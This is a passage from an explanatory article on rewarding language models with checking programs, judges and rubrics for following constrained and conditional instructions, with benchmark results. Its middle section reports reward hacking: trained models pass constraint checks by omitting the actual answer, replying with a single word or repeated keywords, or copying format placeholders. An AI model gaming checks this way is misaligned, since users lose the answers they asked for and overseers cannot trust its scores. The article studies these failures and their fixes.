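2. Split each piece into sentences at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. If any piece doesn't have exactly two sentences, return 0.
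3. Split each sentence at the spaces and count the words. If any sentence doesn't have exactly eight, return 0.
4. Otherwise, return 1.

This simple version would make some mistakes, such as counting the full stop in "Dr. Smith" as the end of a sentence. It also doesn't check meaning, so six sentences of eight random words each would pass.

A training prompt can carry several constraints, and the reward adds up the results:

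reward = sum of (result × multiplier × weight)

If every multiplier and weight is 1, the reward is the number of constraints that the response meets. Like the graded rewards for counting objects, it gives partial credit, so a response that meets four out of five constraints scores higher than one that meets three. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with up to three, although IFEval's prompts have at most three and IFBench's at most two.

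### Tülu 3 before and after

Pyatkin and colleagues' main example is Tülu 3 8B, an open language model. They started from a version already trained on example responses (instruction tuning) and then on preferences with DPO. The table shows the percentage of constraints the model met before and after GRPO, which used the programs' results as the reward.

| Test and type of constraint | After preference training | After training with programs |
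|---|---|---|
| IFEval, all | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| Letter case | 82.9 | 92.0 |
| Format | 94.2 | 99.2 |
| Keywords | 79.3 | 95.4 |
| Length | 68.6 | 89.3 |
| IFBench, all | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Counting | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| Format | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| Words | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| Sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |

The gain on IFBench shows that the generator learned more than the templates it practised. But its score rose by only about 8 points on counting constraints, compared with 41 on word constraints.

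Part of this contrast may arise because short responses meet some constraints more easily than others. Several of the word constraints are prohibitions, such as not repeating any word more than a few times or not starting two consecutive words with the same letter. A one-word response meets both. Many of the counting constraints instead require a minimum, such as at least N pronouns or N different words, which a model can't meet by writing less. Evidence from other models, described below, supports this explanation.

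Reasoning before answering may also help with counting. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with the same kind of reward but had it write out its reasoning first, and it met 67.7% of the counting constraints. The Qwen model differs from Tülu in other ways, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference in their scores.

The numbers used in training also matter. In one experiment, the training and test numbers didn't overlap. For instance, a sentence limit lay between 20 and 40 in training and between 1 and 20 in the test. The generator consistently did worse than one trained on the test range, so its skill was partly tied to the numbers it had trained on. Training on a wider range that included the test numbers worked at least as well as training on the test range alone.

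### The same checkers with DPO and GRPO

A checker can label pairs for DPO as well as score responses for GRPO. Pyatkin and colleagues compared the two methods using the same prompts and checkers. For DPO, they collected responses from five other language models and paired a response that met every constraint with one that broke at least one. This gave 31,751 prompts with usable pairs. For GRPO, the generator wrote its own responses during training.

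| Starting version of Tülu 3 | Test | Before | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | IFEval | 72.8 | 76.9 | 85.8 |
| Instruction-tuned | IFBench | 20.7 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| Preference-trained | IFEval | 81.1 | 79.7 | 89.7 |
| Preference-trained | IFBench | 25.5 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

The scores after training use the strict measure, and the earlier scores may use the looser one, so the small fall from 81.1 to 79.7 may only reflect the change of measure. On IFEval, GRPO beat DPO by 9 or 10 points. On IFBench, which has 300 prompts, it led by 3.4 points (about ten prompts) from one starting version and 1.3 points (about four prompts) from the other, and these leads could easily be chance. GRPO's advantage is therefore clear only for the kinds of constraints that the generator was trained on.

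Both methods used labels from the same programs, so the source of the labels can't explain GRPO's lead. But the methods differ in their training data as well as their formulas. DPO learned from finished responses by other models, whose mistakes may not be the ones Tülu makes, while GRPO learned from Tülu's own mistakes as they changed during training.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated these two differences using maths problems, with a program checking each final answer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which initially solved 47.4% of a standard set of problems. DPO on responses collected before training raised this to 53.7%. When the generator wrote new responses at every step, DPO reached 58.7% and GRPO 58.1%. Collecting new responses only once every hundred steps worked just as well, at 58.9%. Using recent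 responses therefore improved results, while the choice between DPO and GRPO made little difference. This agrees with the audio experiments, where reusing the first round's pairs eventually made the generator worse.

The one comparable test on text constraints was less favourable to DPO. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 72.6% on IFEval before training. DPO on 64 responses per prompt brought it to 71.5%, and eight rounds of DPO with new responses each time left it at 72.6%. The paper's full method, which uses GRPO, reached 83.7%. Guo, Liang and colleagues attribute DPO's poor results to a shortage of usable pairs, since the generator produced both a passing and a failing response for only about a fifth of the 3,625 training prompts, which gives roughly 700 pairs. This can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO can't learn from the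 other prompts either.

The effect of the label's source is harder to determine. A rough comparison is possible because Tülu's developers had also applied DPO to the instruction-tuned version, using their general preference data. That raised IFEval from 72.8 to 81.1 and IFBench from 20.7 to 25.5. From the same starting point, DPO on the checkers' pairs reached only 76.9 and 25.2, so with DPO, exact labels taught constraints no better than preference data did.

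This is a surprisingly good result for preference data, but it doesn't show that overall preferences taught the constraints. The two sets of pairs have different prompts and responses from different models, and the general data may well include pairs built around a constraint, like Lambert's goldfish poems. The 76.9 may also come from a stricter measure than the 81.1.

Lanchantin and colleagues found a larger difference between sources of labels. They trained the Llama model with the same form of DPO in both cases, generating new responses at every step. Its maths score rose from 47.4% to 58.7% when a program checked the answers, but fell to 35.0% when a preference reward model labelled responses to ordinary WildChat requests. The prompts changed along with the labels, so this isn't a clean test either. A clean test would run GRPO on Pyatkin and colleagues' prompts with a preference reward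 model's scores instead of the checkers, which they didn't try.

### Passing the check without answering

Training with programs alone made Tülu's responses less appealing. Its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 33.5% to 21.3%, while its score on a set of school maths problems fell only from 84.3% to 83.2%. AlpacaEval consists mostly of ordinary requests, so the damage extended beyond prompts with difficult constraints.

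In an extreme example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the prompt was a problem about how much a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most. The response also had to include at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, the word "interview" at least five times and four other keywords. The model repeated the keywords in bold instead of solving the problem. It could have done both, because the best price cut, 19.6 yuan, takes only a few lines to work out, which leaves hundreds of words for the keywords.

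In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured how common this problem is. They trained three models, two of them both with and without reasoning, on about 95,000 of Pyatkin and colleagues' prompts. On average, the share of IFBench responses that met their constraints rose from 27.0% to 44.9%. But a judge model's rating of how well the responses answered the underlying request fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

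Word constraints showed the largest gain but also the largest fall in quality, and the responses to them became much shorter. One trained model, asked to explain a piece of code without repeating any word more than five times, replied with the single word "config". The untrained model had written a reasonable explanation that also passed the check. Quality fell by an average of 1.3 points among prompts where the response passed both before and after training, and by 2.1 where training turned a failure into a pass.

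The decline gets worse as training continues. In *LIFT*, the median response from Qwen2.5-7B shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps of training on IFTrain, and to 18 after 390.

A stronger KL penalty doesn't solve the problem. In the image experiments, it preserved the images' appearance without reducing counting accuracy. But when Yoon and colleagues made the penalty strong enough to preserve the quality of the responses, constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%. Perhaps drawing a fourth giraffe requires only a small change to an image, whereas meeting a difficult constraint on every word requires a very different text. The penalty discourages the generator from moving away from its usual responses, whether it rewrites the answer or drops it.

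### Adding a reward for the answer

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to restore the missing incentive with a preference reward model. If V is the programs' reward and S is the reward model's score, the combined reward is

- V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7
- V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or less
- V if V is 0

The threshold of 7 is close to the reward model's average score. A response that meets no constraints earns nothing, however good it is otherwise, so the generator can't get the bonus through quality alone.

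The table shows how this changed the result for the preference-trained version of Tülu.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Programs only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Programs and preference reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The combined reward prevented most of the fall on AlpacaEval, but it also reduced the gain on IFEval by more than half and the gain on IFBench by about three quarters. Shorter training may be partly responsible. This run lasted 1,100 steps with 8 responses per prompt, whereas the researchers usually trained for about 2,000 steps with 16.

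The formula may also have weakened the constraints, because passing a single check is enough to qualify for the bonus. Suppose a prompt has three constraints, each worth 1 point. A polished response that meets one of them scores 1 + 1 = 2, while an unpolished one that meets two scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The difference between a good and a poor reward model score is worth one and a half constraints. Giving the bonus only to responses that meet every constraint would avoid this, but the paper doesn't report testing this.

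Guo and colleagues use a stricter combination, in which a response earns a reward only if it passes every check. One check uses a judge model to infer what the user wants and assess whether the response provides it. They tested for shortcuts with trap prompts, such as one that asks for a blog title in double angle brackets and gives "<<title>>" as the format. A generator that copies "<<title>>" passes the format check without writing a title. When programs alone determined the reward, the generator took such shortcuts on up to 66% of the trap prompts. With the judge's check, the reported rate was 7.6%.

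Yoon and colleagues found a way to do without a judge. They remove the constraints from the prompt and ask how probable the starting model considers the response as an answer to the request alone. A string of keywords is a very improbable answer to a question about flower prices. The measure is

ℓ = average log-probability of each token in the response

where a token is a word or part of a word. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them. The values of ℓ for these two answers serve as a lower and an upper limit. If a response falls between them and meets at least one constraint, it earns a bonus of 0.1. Below the lower limit it keeps only the programs' reward, and above the upper limit it earns nothing.

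The upper limit is there because repetitive text is very predictable. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded higher values of ℓ without limits, one model's responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and were full of repeated phrases, and their quality rating fell from 4.0 to 1.9. With both limits, the average rating across the models stayed about the same, and constraint satisfaction rose by 7.7 points to 34.6%, compared with a gain of 18 points for programs alone. Giving the same bonus for a high rating from a stronger judge model produced better answers but slightly lower constraint satisfaction in the two cases they tested.

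*LIFT*'s questions about content prevented the collapse in length, but the IFBench score rose by less than one point, compared with 16 points for IFTrain. The comparison is somewhat unfair because *LIFT*'s training constraints were less like IFBench's. Still, all three attempts to protect the answer lost more than half of the IFBench gain. Some of the original gain probably didn't come from better instruction following, because the generator had made the constraints easier to meet by leaving out the answer.

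### How errors in the reward affect learning

In *Precision over Diversity*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the reward is sometimes wrong. They distinguished hard constraints, which a program can check, from soft ones, such as a friendly tone, which need a judge model. They had human experts label a sample of responses and measured what percentage of the violations each source of reward caught.

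| Source of reward | Hard constraints | Soft constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 81.2 | – |
| Qwen3-32B, all constraints at once | 30.6 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, one at a time | 59.3 | 54.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, all constraints at once | 65.7 | 63.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one at a time | 69.2 | 74.5 |

Even though their code is exact, the programs missed almost a fifth of the violations that people found. The judge models missed far more, especially when they assessed all the constraints together. Asking about one constraint at a time nearly doubled the share of hard violations that Qwen3-32B caught.

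To see how much such errors matter, Zeng and colleagues trained on hard constraints and deliberately corrupted the reward. With probability p, they gave a response full marks whether or not it had passed. A correct response still earns 1, while an incorrect one now earns p on average, so the expected difference between them is

1 − p

At p = 0.1 the difference is still 0.9, and the researchers saw no loss in performance, but performance declined with more noise. If a judge misses 79% of violations, as Qwen3-32B did for soft constraints, the difference shrinks to about 0.21, assuming it never rejects a correct response.

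This calculation probably overrates judge models, because their errors aren't random. If a reward missed one violation in ten at random, a generator couldn't learn to exploit the misses. But if a judge regularly overlooks the same kind of violation, training will make that violation more common. Zeng and colleagues' training curves are consistent with this. The generator trained only on soft constraints earned rewards about 4% higher than the one trained on hard constraints, yet scored about 2% lower on the tests.

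### Whether hard constraints teach softer ones

Programs can check only some of what users ask for, so their value depends partly on whether training on those requests also helps models follow the rest. Zeng and colleagues trained four models on a dataset of 22,000 prompts, using only the hard constraints, only the soft ones, or both. They averaged the results of five tests, two of which include soft constraints.

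| Model | No further training | Hard only | Soft only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.6 | 57.9 | 55.2 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.0 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.6 | 62.4 | 61.5 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.7 | 46.5 | 44.1 | 46.7 |

Training on hard constraints beat training on soft ones for every model, even though hard constraints made up only 22% of the prompts. Training on hard constraints alone beat training on both types for two of the four models and did worse for the other two, by less than a point each time. These averages don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that training on hard constraints alone is consistently better than training on both.

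On the two tests that include soft constraints, training on hard constraints did as well as or better than training on soft ones in seven of eight comparisons, though never by more than two points. This suggests that some of the skill carries over to soft constraints. But those tests also contain hard constraints, and the paper doesn't report results for the soft ones separately, so part of the improvement may have come from the hard ones.

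Yoon and colleagues found much less transfer. Across three tests that use rubrics, training with programs alone improved only 14 of 45 results. For Tülu 3, the share of FollowBench responses that met every constraint fell from 65.3% to 58.9%. On another test, its format score rose from 51.4% to 55.4%, but its score for useful and accurate answers fell from 58.9% to 50.0%.

The amount and type of training may explain the disagreement. Zeng and colleagues had about 4,900 prompts with hard constraints, whereas Yoon and colleagues used 95,000, many with unusual requirements, such as never repeating a word or putting every word in square brackets. Since responses keep shrinking as training continues, moderate training on ordinary constraints might help with softer requirements and heavy training on unusual ones might hurt, but nobody has tested this directly.

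Zeng and colleagues got their best results from mixing hard and soft constraints. They dropped prompts on which the generator never earned a reward during a trial run, and allowed at most one soft constraint per prompt, which makes judging easier. The average for Qwen2.5-7B rose to 64.8, compared with 57.9 for hard constraints alone. Accurate rewards and varied constraints therefore seem to work well together, though some of the gain may also come from removing prompts that gave GRPO no learning signal.

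### Scores in late 2026

The IFBench scores from 2025 are now badly out of date. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* lists Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9%. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, removed the test from its overall index in June because the test's scores no longer separated the leading models.

Developers also now routinely train language models with programs that check their outputs. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, includes 14,000 prompts whose constraints Python can check. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using programs and judges together, and reports a gain of 24.7% on IFBench during reinforcement learning.

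Models with high scores still fail some countable constraints. *LIFT*'s test asks for whole documents and checks them with programs, plus a judge model for the content. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 when each constraint applied to one section, but 0.71 when the constraints applied to the whole text, as they do in IFBench. The best model on whole-text constraints, Kimi K3, reached 0.84. Leading models were nearly perfect at using the right number of emoji, but their results varied much more on lists, tables and letter case.

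Some of the improvement on IFBench may also have made the answers worse. Yoon and colleagues had three strong judge models rate how well leading models answered IFBench's requests, and models that met more constraints tended to get lower ratings. All the models they compared answered well when the constraints were removed, but adding the constraints back lowered ratings most for the models with the highest constraint scores. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave an explanation without a constraint that the judges rated 9.3 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its entire response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which passed the check and got a rating of 2.

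## Conditional instructions, where neither raters nor programs check easily

A program can count the numbers in a reply without knowing what the reply is about. With a conditional instruction, the program first has to work out which requirement applies. Suppose the café's owner now writes, "If the review is negative, apologise and list three remedies. Otherwise, thank the customer in one sentence." Counting remedies is easy once somebody has decided that the review is negative, but a word counter can't decide whether "Lovely cake, if you have forty minutes to spare" is negative.

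A missing element is also harder to judge, because a reply without an apology breaks the instruction after a bad review but follows it after a good one. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how language models carry out such rules, describes them as a test on the input followed by one of two actions. One of its examples is a rule that sends refund messages to billing and everything else to support. If the café's reply lacks a needed apology, the generator may have misread the review, or read it correctly and left the apology out.

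Raters also have to do both parts. Suppose a rater reads the review carefully half the time and, independently, looks for the apology half the time. The rater then does both in a quarter of comparisons. By the earlier calculation, it takes about 60 pairs to tell the effect from chance, compared with 15 if only the reply needed checking. If one review in ten is negative, collecting those 60 pairs takes about 600 comparisons.

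### Ways of combining constraints

ComplexBench, a test of 1,150 instructions, covers conditions along with other ways of combining constraints. In *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024) distinguish the following types.

| Type | What the output has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| And | Meet several constraints at once | Summarise a news story in bullet points, using at most 100 words |
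| Chain | Complete several tasks in order | Introduce the *Mona Lisa* by giving its year, then its background, then its impact |
| Selection | Follow the branch whose condition holds | Describe a painting in English if it contains an animal, otherwise in Chinese |
| Nested | Combine these types, such as one selection inside another | If a comment is negative, analyse the reasons, then branch again on whether they concern the product |

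When the researchers sampled real requests from a chat service, they found selection and nesting mainly in requests from business users. GPT-4, the best model they tested, met 88% of the requirements in And instructions, about 77% in both Chain and Selection instructions, and 67.5% in instructions that combined Chain and Selection.

A model can also easily pass Selection by luck. In the two-branch instructions that annotators wrote, the first branch was correct about 70% of the time, so a model that always took it would have looked fairly competent. Wen and colleagues therefore wrote extra versions with different conditions, for example by replacing the *Mona Lisa* with a painting of a galloping horse. In their strictest test, a model passes only if it handles every version of an instruction correctly. GPT-4 passed this test on 14.9% of the nested instructions.

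Newer models still have this weakness, at least with video. In *Video-IFBench* (2026), the conditions concern what happens in a clip. Gemini 3 Flash completed 66.7% of the tasks with two branches but 56.5% with four, and most models did better when the correct branch came first.

### Scoring only the branch that applies

Adding up a checklist in the usual way gives wrong scores when some of its questions don't apply. The owner's instruction gives three questions: does the reply apologise, does it list exactly three remedies, and does it thank the customer in one sentence? The table scores four replies to a negative review, first on all three questions and then on the two that apply.

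| Reply | All three questions | Applicable questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Apologises and lists two remedies | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Only thanks the customer, in one sentence | 1/3 | 0 |
| Apologises and lists three remedies | 2/3 | 1 |
| Apologises, lists three remedies and adds a sentence of thanks | 1 | 1 |

The flat checklist gives the same score to an imperfect apology and a reply that ignores the complaint. If a GRPO group contained only these two kinds of reply, the generator would learn nothing from it. The flat checklist also gives full marks only to the reply that carries out both branches, so training on it would teach the generator to do everything the instruction mentions. Dropping the inapplicable question fixes both problems but doesn't penalize the unneeded thanks. If the owner minds them, the checklist needs another question.

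Developers can also put the condition into each question, as in "If the review is negative, does the reply apologise?" This fits the recommendation in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al.) that a judge should be able to assess each criterion in isolation. A question that doesn't apply then gets an automatic yes, so the first two replies score 2/3 and 1/3. For a single prompt, GRPO treats these scores the same as 1/2 and 0, because it standardises scores within each group. The choice matters only when developers add the checklist score to another reward before standardising, because the automatic yes narrows the gap between the replies.

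ComplexBench handles the problem by recording which questions depend on which. For a selection, one question is whether the response took the right branch, and the questions about that branch depend on it. With yes as 1 and no as 0, the final answer to a question is

r′ = r × (the answers to all the questions it depends on, multiplied together)

so taking the wrong branch turns every later answer into a no. The first café reply then scores 2/3 (right branch, apology, wrong number of remedies) and the second scores 0.

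On 500 pairs of responses, this scoring agreed with people's comparisons 61.4% of the time. Agreement was 57.4% when Wen and colleagues ignored the dependencies and 51.2% when the judge model gave each response an overall score from 1 to 10. Accounting for the dependencies therefore produced a modest net gain of about 20 pairs. The pairs covered all types of instruction, not just selections.

Programs can still help once a language model has found the right part of the response. In ComplexBench, the model copies out that part and a program tests it. In the café example, the model would extract the remedies and the program would count them. On questions suited to programs, this method agreed with people 95.4% of the time, compared with 82.0% for the language model alone.

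### Questions that depend on an object being there

Checklists for images have a similar problem. A vision model may answer that an image contains no motorcycle and then that the motorcycle is blue. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by having a language model split the prompt into small facts, write a question for each, and list which questions depend on others. If the answer to "Is there a motorcycle?" is no, the vision model skips the question about its colour.

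A skipped question can be counted as a no or left out of the total. One of the paper's prompts, "a blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors", gives five questions: whether there is a motorcycle, whether it is blue, whether there are doors, whether their paint is chipped, and whether the motorcycle is parked by them. Suppose one image shows a red motorcycle far from some chipped doors, and another shows only the chipped doors. The first scores 3/5. The second scores 2/5 if skipped questions count as no, but 2/3 if they are left out. Leaving them out would reward the generator for omitting the motorcycle.

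In the café example, dropping the question was right because the review made it irrelevant and the generator can't change the review. Here the generator caused the problem by omitting an object, so the skipped questions should count against it. Cho and colleagues' main method does this by scoring them as "no".

With the vision model PaLI, this method matched people's answers to individual questions 73.8% of the time. Dropping the skipped questions lowered the match rate to 71.4%, and ignoring the dependencies lowered it to 65.2%. Part of this advantage may come from the scoring, because annotators could mark questions as invalid, and the comparison may have counted those as no.

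The choice of scoring rule hardly affected agreement with people's overall ratings of how well each image fitted its prompt. The correlation was 0.57 when skipped questions counted as "no", 0.56 when they were dropped, and 0.57 when the dependencies were ignored. The researchers would have had almost no reason to prefer one rule based on the overall ratings.

### How well judges handle conditions

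IF-RewardBench, which showed how poorly reward models rank responses to instructions with several constraints, also includes selections. Wen and colleagues, whose team overlaps with ComplexBench's, gathered about 24,600 instructions from existing tests, real applications and a language model, and kept 842. For each instruction, a single language model wrote eight responses. Where an existing test supplied a program to check constraints, the team used it. Otherwise two people judged every constraint, and a third settled disagreements.

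These judgements produce a preference graph, a network in which each link runs from one response to another that meets all the same constraints and at least one more. The café's first two replies show why the checklist has to settle the condition first. If the checklist included the question about thanks, each reply would meet a constraint that the other broke, so the graph would not link them.

People then reviewed the links and kept 71.2%. They removed pairs in which the response that broke a constraint was better written. This makes the labels cleaner, but it also excludes the cases where writing quality conflicts with the constraint, so reward models may do even worse on ordinary preference data than they do here.

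Given a checklist, judge models assessed numbers and formats best and had the most trouble with style and with adopting a role or scenario. They also did worse on Chain and Selection than on single constraints or And. This breakdown doesn't cover dedicated reward models, which give only an overall score, so it is unclear how much conditional instructions contribute to their poor results.

Judges had the most difficulty identifying violations. Gemini 3 Pro's F1 score, which combines the share of cases a judge finds with how often it is right about them, was 0.91 on constraints that responses met but 0.68 on constraints they broke. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge in Viswanathan and colleagues' checklist experiments, scored 0.84 and 0.25. People scored 0.92 and 0.74, so violations were harder for them too.

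System prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user writes to it, add another choice between rules. One system prompt in the benchmark requires a single sentence in double quotation marks, but the user then asks for at least two sentences in single quotation marks. The system prompt has priority, so a judge that rewards the two-sentence answer applies the wrong rule. The table gives Kendall's tau for overall comparisons, where 0 means no better than chance. The last column is an estimate for the system prompts outside the group with frequent conflicts, assuming every instruction counts equally.

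| Judge | No system prompt, one turn | All system prompts | Frequent conflicts | Other system prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.40 | 0.21 | −0.47 | 0.38 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.36 | 0.19 | −0.57 | 0.38 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.15 | 0.04 | −0.49 | 0.17 |

Only 50 of the 247 instructions with system prompts contain conflicts, but these seem to account for nearly all of the decline. On those instructions, most judges consistently preferred the wrong response, and a generator trained on their preferences would learn to ignore the system prompt. With a checklist, Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.6 did almost as well on system prompts as on single-turn instructions, probably because the checklist already specified which rule applied.

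It is not yet known whether the benchmark predicts training outcomes. Wen and colleagues tested it only with best-of-8 selection, on 300 new instructions. Judges that scored higher on IF-RewardBench tended to select better responses, and this correlation was stronger than for three earlier benchmarks. But the differences between judges were small. With overall comparisons, the responses they selected met between 80% and 86% of their constraints.

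When used to select the best response, overall comparisons did better than checklists for eight of the twelve general models, even though checklists had ranked responses better for all twelve. Ties may explain the difference, because several responses often pass the same number of checklist questions, and the researchers averaged the quality of tied responses. Overall comparisons of every pair leave fewer ties. Reinforcement learning would use all eight scores rather than only the highest, so the ranking results may be more relevant there.

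### Training on instructions with branches

*LsrIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, January 2026) is a training method that rewards only the applicable branch of a conditional instruction. GPT-4.1 added constraints to existing requests and arranged them in parallel, in sequence or as conditions, producing about 10,600 conditional structures. GPT-4.1 also decides whether each condition holds for the input. Programs check requirements such as length, a trained reward model checks softer ones such as style, and GRPO trains the model on the combined result.

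In a sequence, each failed step multiplies the reward for later steps by λ. If the first of three steps fails and the other two succeed, λ = 0.5 gives (0 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 1/3, whereas a plain average gives 2/3.

ComplexBench scores rose by 0.3 to 6.5 points for all six models that Ren and colleagues trained. The evidence that rewarding only one branch caused the gains is weaker. For one 7-billion-parameter model, removing this feature lowered the IFEval score from 71.5 to 67.9 and the score on CFBench, another instruction test, from 47 to 44. IFEval contains no selections, so the feature may have helped mainly by making the reward less noisy. Separate scores for the ComplexBench selections, with and without the feature, would have been more informative.

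The method also depends on GPT-4.1 reading the condition correctly. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment with corrupted rewards, an error gave a bad response undeserved credit. Choosing the wrong branch is worse, because it also takes credit away from good responses. If the judge chooses the wrong branch for a share e of prompts, a reply that follows the right branch earns 1 − e on average and one that follows the wrong branch earns e. The difference is

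1 − 2e

or 0.8 when e is 0.1, compared with 0.9 for the same rate of undeserved credit. Since the condition usually depends only on the prompt, a person could check it once before training, which would be much cheaper than checking every response.

A softer remedy is to weight each question by the probability that it applies. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, calculate the adjusted score for a question as

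adjusted score = p × (c + (1 − c) × λ)

where p is the judge's score for the question, c is the probability that its precondition holds, and λ is the share of credit that remains if it doesn't. They set λ to 0 for conditions, 0.2 for strong prerequisites and 0.6 for weak ones. If a judge is 60% sure that the review with the forty-minute wait is negative, a clear apology earns 0.6 instead of 1, and a sentence of thanks earns 0.4.

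Lv and colleagues trained two models with this reward, with a flat sum, and with a hard rule that removes all credit when a precondition fails. They tested them on medical, legal and writing tasks.

| Way of adding up the rubric | Qwen2.5-7B, average score | Llama-3.1-8B, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Flat sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard rule | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Weighted by probability | 72.6 | 73.9 |

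The hard rule did worse than ignoring the dependencies, perhaps because a single mistake about a precondition cancels every answer that depends on it. This doesn't necessarily count against dropping the inapplicable branch at the café, because many dependencies in these rubrics are prerequisites within the response, such as getting the facts right before earning credit for using evidence, and partial credit makes sense for those. Weighting also restores some of the incentive to do both branches, because a reply that apologises, lists remedies and gives thanks earns credit for both, though the incentive is small when the judge is nearly certain about the review.

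*AdvancedIF* comes closer to instructions from real users. Experts wrote its 1,645 test conversations, 507 of which test system prompts. Another category includes instructions that depend on one another. For each conversation, the experts wrote a rubric covering only the instructions that apply to the final turn, so they have decided whether most conditions apply before a judge sees any response.

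For training, a fine-tuned model wrote the rubrics and another judged the responses. The share of responses that met every criterion rose from 42.4% to 51.5% for system prompts and from 60.7% to 66.4% for complex single-turn instructions. The paper doesn't report results for conditional instructions separately or include a comparison with a generator trained on overall preferences.

A response earned a reward of 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise. After training with this reward, the model averaged 58.1% across the three categories, compared with 53.6% when the reward was the share of criteria met and 51.4% before training. The test also counts only complete successes, which favours the stricter reward. With this reward, it is especially important to leave the inapplicable branch out of the checklist. If the café's checklist kept all three questions, a correct reply to a negative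 review would earn 0, and only a reply that carried out both branches would earn 1.

### Conditions under overall preferences

No study seems to have isolated conditional instructions in training on overall preferences. All the training results above come from separate criteria, and IF-RewardBench doesn't report how reward models score on selections. We therefore don't know whether people notice when a response follows the wrong branch as they compare whole responses, or whether a reward model learns to connect the condition with the action.

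The second part would be fairly easy to test by combining ComplexBench's changed conditions with the fixed images in Su and colleagues' CrossPairs. Take two replies, A with an apology and three remedies and B with one sentence of thanks, and score both after a negative review and after a positive one. The measure would be

[r(A, negative) − r(B, negative)] + [r(B, positive) − r(A, positive)]

As in the apple example, any general tendency to score one reply or one review higher cancels out, so a reward model that just gives long apologies higher scores gets zero. A positive result means that the score depends on whether the reply matches the review.

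A training experiment would also need to report compliance on each branch separately. If nine in ten reviews are positive, a generator that thanks every customer follows the instruction 90% of the time, even though it never apologises to the unhappy ones.
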